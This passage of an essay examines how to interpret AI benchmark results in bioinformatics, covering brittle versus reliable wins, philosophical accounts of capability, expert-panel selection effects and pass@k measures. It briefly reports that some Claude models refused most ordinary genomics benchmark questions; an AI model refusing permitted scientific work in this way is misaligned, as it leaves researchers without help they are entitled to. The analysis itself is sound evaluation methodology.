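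The rule is cheap to apply. At Vals AI's prices, five attempts at a BioMysteryBench problem cost about $2 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $15 with Claude Opus 5.5, which is probably much less than a laboratory experiment to test a wrong gene would cost. The rule can't replace checks on the data, because all five runs may miss the same damaged file.

For Opus 4.6's 23 difficult problems, a rule that required at least four matching answers out of five would have accepted the right answers to all four reliable wins and rejected the right answers to all four brittle ones. But on 18 of the 23 problems, the model gave at least three wrong answers. The rule would have accepted more wrong answers than right ones if the model usually repeated the same wrong answer on those problems, but almost no wrong answers if they varied. Anthropic has the wrong answers, which would show how often they matched, but has published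 only the solve counts.

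## What a benchmark success supports about a model's capability

When a model solves a problem in one of five attempts, people disagree about whether the model "can" solve it. They disagree partly about what "can" means, a question philosophers were debating long before anyone tested a language model.

### What it takes to have a capability

Suppose a darts novice throws five darts and one hits the bullseye. Most people would say that the novice got lucky and still can't hit bullseyes. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used a case like this in the 1970s to argue that success doesn't entail ability. A basic rule in most logics of possibility is that whatever actually happens must have been possible, but Kenny argued that ability doesn't follow this rule.

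Kenny also argued that someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards is able to draw a card that is either red or black, but it doesn't follow that they are able to draw a red one, or able to draw a black one. Some brittle wins may be similar. Suppose a model always narrows the twelve-sample problem to ten genes that include the right one, then picks one at random. It is able to produce that shortlist, but by Kenny's standard it isn't able to name the right gene, even when it happens to pick it.

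Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan gave a more permissive account in *Agentive Modals* (2017). In their view, someone can do a thing if and only if some action is practically available to them such that, if they tried that action, they would do the thing. The action doesn't have to be the one they would usually pick. GPT-5.5 answered the virus query correctly on only one of three attempts, when it happened to find the program gget virus. It could have run that program on the other two attempts, and it would probably have got the right answer. So on this account, GPT-5.5 was able to answer the query on all three attempts.

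It is harder to say whether a lucky guess shows a capability. Any model could type the name of the right gene, and doing so would work every time. Unless something rules that action out, every model counts as able to solve every problem. A natural reply is that the action isn't practically available to a model that doesn't know which name is right, just as releasing a dart at exactly the right angle isn't practically available to a novice. On that view, a tester has to know how the model got its answer before deciding whether one success in five attempts shows a capability.

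In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin say, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at doing it if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes the novice, and "tried" matters because some failed attempts aren't tries. If a safety filter blocked four of the five attempts before the model opened the files, a score of 1 out of 5 is very weak evidence of what the model can do. If the model worked on the problem all five times and named the wrong gene in four of them, it probably lacks the capability in their sense.

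*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability when the model's solve rate p is at least some threshold δ, to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". How strongly one success in five attempts supports capability depends heavily on δ. Under a uniform prior, that result gives an 89% probability that p is at least 0.1, but only an 11% probability that it is at least 0.5.

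All this still concerns a single problem. People who ask whether a biologist can find the gene in one set of files usually want to know whether the biologist can do it with the next set. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. By that definition, a single success or failure doesn't show whether a model has the capability.

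These accounts differ more over the meaning of "capability" than over what the model does. If someone knew that a model solves fresh knockdown problems 20% of the time and what its wrong answers looked like, it would hardly matter whether they called that a capability. The wording causes problems when readers take "can" in a report to mean "reliably does".

### From solved problems to "better than experts"

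Anthropic wrote that on a meaningful fraction of the human-difficult problems, Claude "outperforms panels of five domain experts". Taken literally, this is a claim about some problems in one benchmark. It is tempting to go further and conclude that Claude exceeds experts at bioinformatics. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The answers that earned points are right.
2. The wins come from a method that the model can repeat.
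3. The experts had a fair chance at the same problems.
4. The problems represent the work.

The first premise is probably true for most of the 17 problems that remain after Anthropic removed six of the original 23. No expert on the panel solved these problems, so no independent solver has confirmed the answer keys. However, the keys come from controlled facts and never depended on anyone solving the problems. The removals are still a reason for some doubt, and a question could be ambiguous or a grader lenient even if the key is correct.

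Brittle wins weaken the argument's second premise. Of the nine difficult problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved four only once or twice in five attempts. Someone defending the argument could rely only on the four reliable wins, which would leave a real but much smaller achievement. They could also reply that brittle wins are an early stage, and that later models will solve the same problems dependably.

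Li and Ho report how pass rates were spread across the 129 simulated genomics problems in GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI benchmark. That spread gives some support to the second reply. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Never solved | Solved less than half the time | Solved at least half the time | Solved less than half the time, as a share of all solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
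| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 27.2% | 8.5% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 24.1% | 30.2% | 44% |

A brittle win in BioMysteryBench is also a problem solved less than half the time, so the last column is roughly comparable to Opus 4.6's 44%. Across four models, the figure in that column fell by more than half. The middle group hardly changed in size while the dependable group grew from 2 problems to 39, which suggests that models solve problems unreliably before they solve them dependably. Recall can't explain the improvement, because the data are simulated.

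The published shares don't track individual problems, so some problems may have gone directly from never solved to nearly always solved. The number of runs per problem can also affect the table, because more runs reveal more of the problems that the model rarely solves.

### How strong the expert panels were

The third premise needs the most support. A problem was classed as human-solvable if at least one of up to five experts got it right, and as human-difficult otherwise. If each of five experts has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%. With only three experts, it is 51%. Anthropic's post doesn't report how many experts tried each problem.

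It may seem odd to give an expert a 20% chance. Surely an expert either knows how to do the analysis or doesn't? Studies that give many analysts the same data suggest otherwise:

- The 29 teams that studied red cards in soccer produced estimates ranging from slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin to nearly three times the odds.
- Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams used the same sequence of steps. On five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant effect and the rest didn't.
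- Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams in ecology and evolutionary biology. One dataset concerned whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant, some in each direction.

Many of the questions in those studies allow several sound analyses, whereas an expert who picks a less suitable method on BioMysteryBench gets the problem wrong. But the studies do show that the result depends on which expert analyzes the data. An expert's failed attempt, like a single run of a model, is one sample from a wide range of possible analyses.

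The human score of zero on the human-difficult set reflects a selection effect, because Anthropic chose the problems on which humans had scored zero. If every expert had a 20% chance of solving each problem, a new panel of five would solve about 67% of them.

The true figure is probably lower, since some of the problems must be much harder than that. Beta curves, which described how a model's solve rates vary between problems, can give a rough range for experts too. Assume that five experts tried every problem. Many different curves would then leave about 23 of the 99 unsolved:

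- **Experts' chances vary smoothly** (a = 1, b = 1.5). A new expert would solve about 13% of the 23 problems, and a new panel of five would solve about ten of them.
- **Most problems are nearly certain or nearly hopeless** (a = 0.3, b = 0.19). A new expert would solve about 5%, and a new panel about four problems.

Opus 4.6 averaged 23.5% and solved nine of the problems in five attempts. Under either curve, it would beat a new expert working alone, but it is unclear whether it would beat a new panel.

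A better comparison avoids the selection by using all 99 problems, of which 76 were solved by at least one expert. Opus 4.6 solved nine problems in the difficult set at least once in five runs, and at least 64 in the solvable set, the minimum consistent with the published shares of reliable and brittle wins. The curve fitted to its results gives about 65 for the solvable set, for a total of 74 or 75. Five runs of Opus 4.6 therefore solved almost the same number of problems as a panel of up to five experts, which fits Anthropic's more modest statement that current models are "on par with human experts".

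There were also around ten problems that at least one expert solved and Opus 4.6 never did. If Claude's wins on human-difficult problems show that it outperforms experts, then these problems show the opposite.

The case for the models is much stronger now, and it doesn't depend on the human-difficult set. Of the 90 problems left after the removals, experts solved 73 (81%) at least once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 81.11% on a single attempt in Vals AI's November table, so one run of the model now does as well as the best of up to five experts. A typical expert must do worse than the best of a panel, so Sonnet 5.5 almost certainly beats a typical expert on these questions as the panel answered them.

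Anthropic's post doesn't say how long the experts worked, which tools they used, or whether they had anything at stake in getting the answer. An expert who gave up after two hours might have succeeded after ten. Sonnet 5.5 is clearly faster, averaging 18 minutes and $2.95 per problem, but a speed advantage doesn't show what each could do with enough time. The panel, on the other hand, should benefit from variety, because five people with different training differ more than five runs of one model.

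### Whether the problems represent the work

Most of a bioinformatician's job isn't answering questions that have one short, controlled answer. If success on such questions indicates a general skill, models that do well on BioMysteryBench should also do well on other tests of biological data analysis.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most demanding benchmarks. Agents received the raw data, the research objective and a description of the methods from each of 20 published studies. They had to produce 138 result files in total, such as tables of genes whose activity changed. A file passed if it matched the published one closely enough to keep its main biological meaning, based on a threshold that experts helped to set. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The 13 models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.48.

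The table compares two of the models that have scores on BioMysteryBench, BixBench3 and GeneBench-Pro:

| Benchmark | Built by | What one problem asks for | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench | Anthropic | One controlled fact about a dataset | 71% | 80% |
| BixBench3 | Edison Scientific | The main results of a whole study, with the methods supplied | 48% | 46% |
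| GeneBench-Pro | OpenAI | One estimate that depends on several earlier decisions | 29% | 16% |

(The 80% is a weighted average of Anthropic's two scores for Opus 4.8 on the reduced set. The 71% comes from Vals AI, whose harness gave Claude Opus 5 a score about three points below Anthropic's.)

Both models score much lower in the bottom row than in the top row, and their ranking changes. Each does better than the other on the benchmark its own maker built, and they are nearly level on the outside one. The cause could be what each company chooses to train for, or its idea of a good problem. Tuning the problems to suit GPT models is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI used those models to find weaknesses in draft problems and expected this to make the benchmark harder for them, if anything.

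One reason the scores differ so much is the length of the problems. The typical GeneBench-Pro problem has six points where a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. If a model chose correctly 81% of the time at each point, independently, it would get all six right 28% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model's actual errors are less evenly spread, since it failed nearly half of the problems on every attempt and solved others most of the time. Li and Ho find that models often detect a warning sign in the data but don't change the analysis in response.

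Koch and colleagues also suspect that early errors accumulate over long analyses, but their results fit this only partly. Files three or more steps from the raw data passed 24% of the time, files two steps away passed 44%, and files one step away passed 30%. If accumulated errors were the only cause, files one step away should have passed most often. The amount of raw data seems to matter at least as much. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of it and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100.

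Some of the difference comes from grading. Li and Ho point out that a long analysis of real data offers many defensible choices, and that a benchmark may accept only the ones its designer thought of. If a sound choice at each of six steps had a 10% chance of leading to an answer marked wrong, a perfect analyst would score only 53%. *BixBench3* reduces this problem by telling the agent which methods to use, so it doesn't test whether the agent can choose a method. Koch and colleagues say that success on it doesn't show that agents can decide which analyses are worth doing. Benchmarks tend to leave out or simulate judgment because it is the hardest part of the work to grade.

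Formatting also affects scores. Claude Opus 5 did well on most *BixBench3* tasks but formatted some files incorrectly on three of them and scored 0.41. A colleague would probably have fixed those files in minutes.

Partial credit can make a score higher than the share of usable answers. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested agents on 97 multi-step analyses, giving them each step as a new message in one long session. The best combination of model and harness averaged 0.57, but no combination scored 0.7 or more on over 24% of the steps at the first try, excluding steps where the agent chose from a fixed list of answers. When agents were told that an answer had failed and were allowed up to three tries in total, the best average rose to 0.67. A scientist with new data can't give that feedback, because it requires an answer key.

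In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues found the same gap in a much broader set of 750 tasks written by working scientists. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the available credit but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, where passing meant earning at least 70% of a task's credit. It passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those that came with files or links, which are closer to the work in BioMysteryBench.

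A high overall score can hide weakness on a benchmark's harder questions. Three agents scored 81% to 83% overall on CompBioBench. On its hardest questions, *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* reports scores of 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, 59% for GPT-5.4 and 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The title's terms "well-scoped" and "verifiable" fairly describe the problems the models are good at.

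Newer models have raised these scores without closing the gaps. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro, where the best score at the benchmark's launch was 31.5%. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, up from 28.7% earlier, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test or its settings. On *LifeSciBench*, it reports 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't state whether this is the share of credit earned or of tasks passed. If it is credit, the score is only slightly above GPT-Rosalind's 57.6%.

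None of these benchmarks covers routine laboratory work very well either. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks about such work in November, on the grounds that images chosen for scientific papers may be less ambiguous than what scientists see every day.

The best argument for the models is that a low score doesn't mean experts would do better. GeneBench-Pro's reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, but we can't infer from that how many experts would get the right answer. People also make formatting mistakes and choose methods that a benchmark's designer didn't expect. So the fourth premise fails, and we can't use it to conclude that models are "better than experts at bioinformatics", but its failure doesn't show that experts are better. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the best models now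 match or beat individual experts on well-specified questions with one checkable answer. We can't assume that they would do as well on a whole study.

### Matching the measure to the claim

Whether a success rate is poor or excellent can depend on what the model will be used for.

If a laboratory sends an agent a new dataset each week and acts on the answer without checking it, the relevant measure is single-attempt accuracy on problems like the laboratory's own. If that accuracy is 81% and a project depends on five separate answers, all five will be right only about 35% of the time. For a repeated job that has to work every time, such as a nightly check of incoming samples, pass^k is the better measure.

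In discovery, by contrast, a group looking for a drug target may be happy with one good answer in 20 if an experiment can identify it. Here pass@k is the right measure, together with the cost of k attempts and the error rate of the check. OpenAI argues that GeneBench-Pro's success rates are already valuable, because an attempt costs several dollars and 20 to 40 hours of an expert's time costs thousands. The argument holds when checking an answer costs much less than finding it. If an expert has to repeat the analysis to check the answer, most of the saving disappears.

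The appropriate measure of a dangerous capability is pass@k, with k set to the largest number of attempts a determined person could make. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many times, and may be able to tell when an attempt has worked. A solve rate of 0.2 is therefore not reassuring, and calling the success "brittle" would be misleading. The permissive account of Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan is more useful here, because it matters only whether some available course of action leads to success.

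Some developers already report success rates for both a single attempt and several attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would have understated what a user willing to retry could get from either model.

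Repeated failure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A model that fails all 100 attempts could still have a solve rate as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A single success may be a guess if the test has few possible answers, so someone should read that attempt before drawing conclusions from it.

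How refusals should be scored also depends on the purpose of the test. Vals AI counts them as failures, which suits a scientist choosing a model, since a refusal is no use to them. In a test for danger, that scoring would measure the model's safeguards together with its capability, and the safeguards can fail while the capability remains. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its GeneBench-Pro results because they refused most of the questions. Counting those refusals as failures would have given the models scores near zero regardless of their skill at genomics.

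### What a report should publish

The most useful data to publish are the results of every attempt at every problem, including the wrong answers. Readers can use them to calculate single-attempt accuracy, pass@k or pass^k, and to see whether the model repeats the same mistake or gives different wrong answers. Reports should also include the time and token limits, and count refusals, timeouts and wrong answers separately.

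A claim about experts needs the same detail: how many people tried each problem, how long they spent, which tools they had and what each person answered. If the claim depends on problems that people failed, a second panel should try those problems. For BioMysteryBench's remaining 17 problems, this would take at most 85 more expert attempts, and it would measure the effect of selection instead of leaving it to guesswork.

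To support a claim about a kind of work, a report should also break the score down by skill. Kurjan and Cribbs argue that a single end-to-end score combines abilities that fail for different reasons, and the results above support this. A score of 81% on bioinformatics could come from a model that always succeeds on small datasets and rarely succeeds on large ones.

Transcripts are worth releasing where safety and privacy allow. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that they contain information about a model's capability beyond its score, even on benchmarks that models have almost solved. In some fields, this information was in the reasoning and tool use, and the model's messages added nothing. Publishing only the final message would therefore omit the best evidence of whether the model succeeded by using a method or by guessing.

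For BioMysteryBench, most of this already exists. Five attempts at 99 problems make 495 answers per model, which would fit in one spreadsheet.
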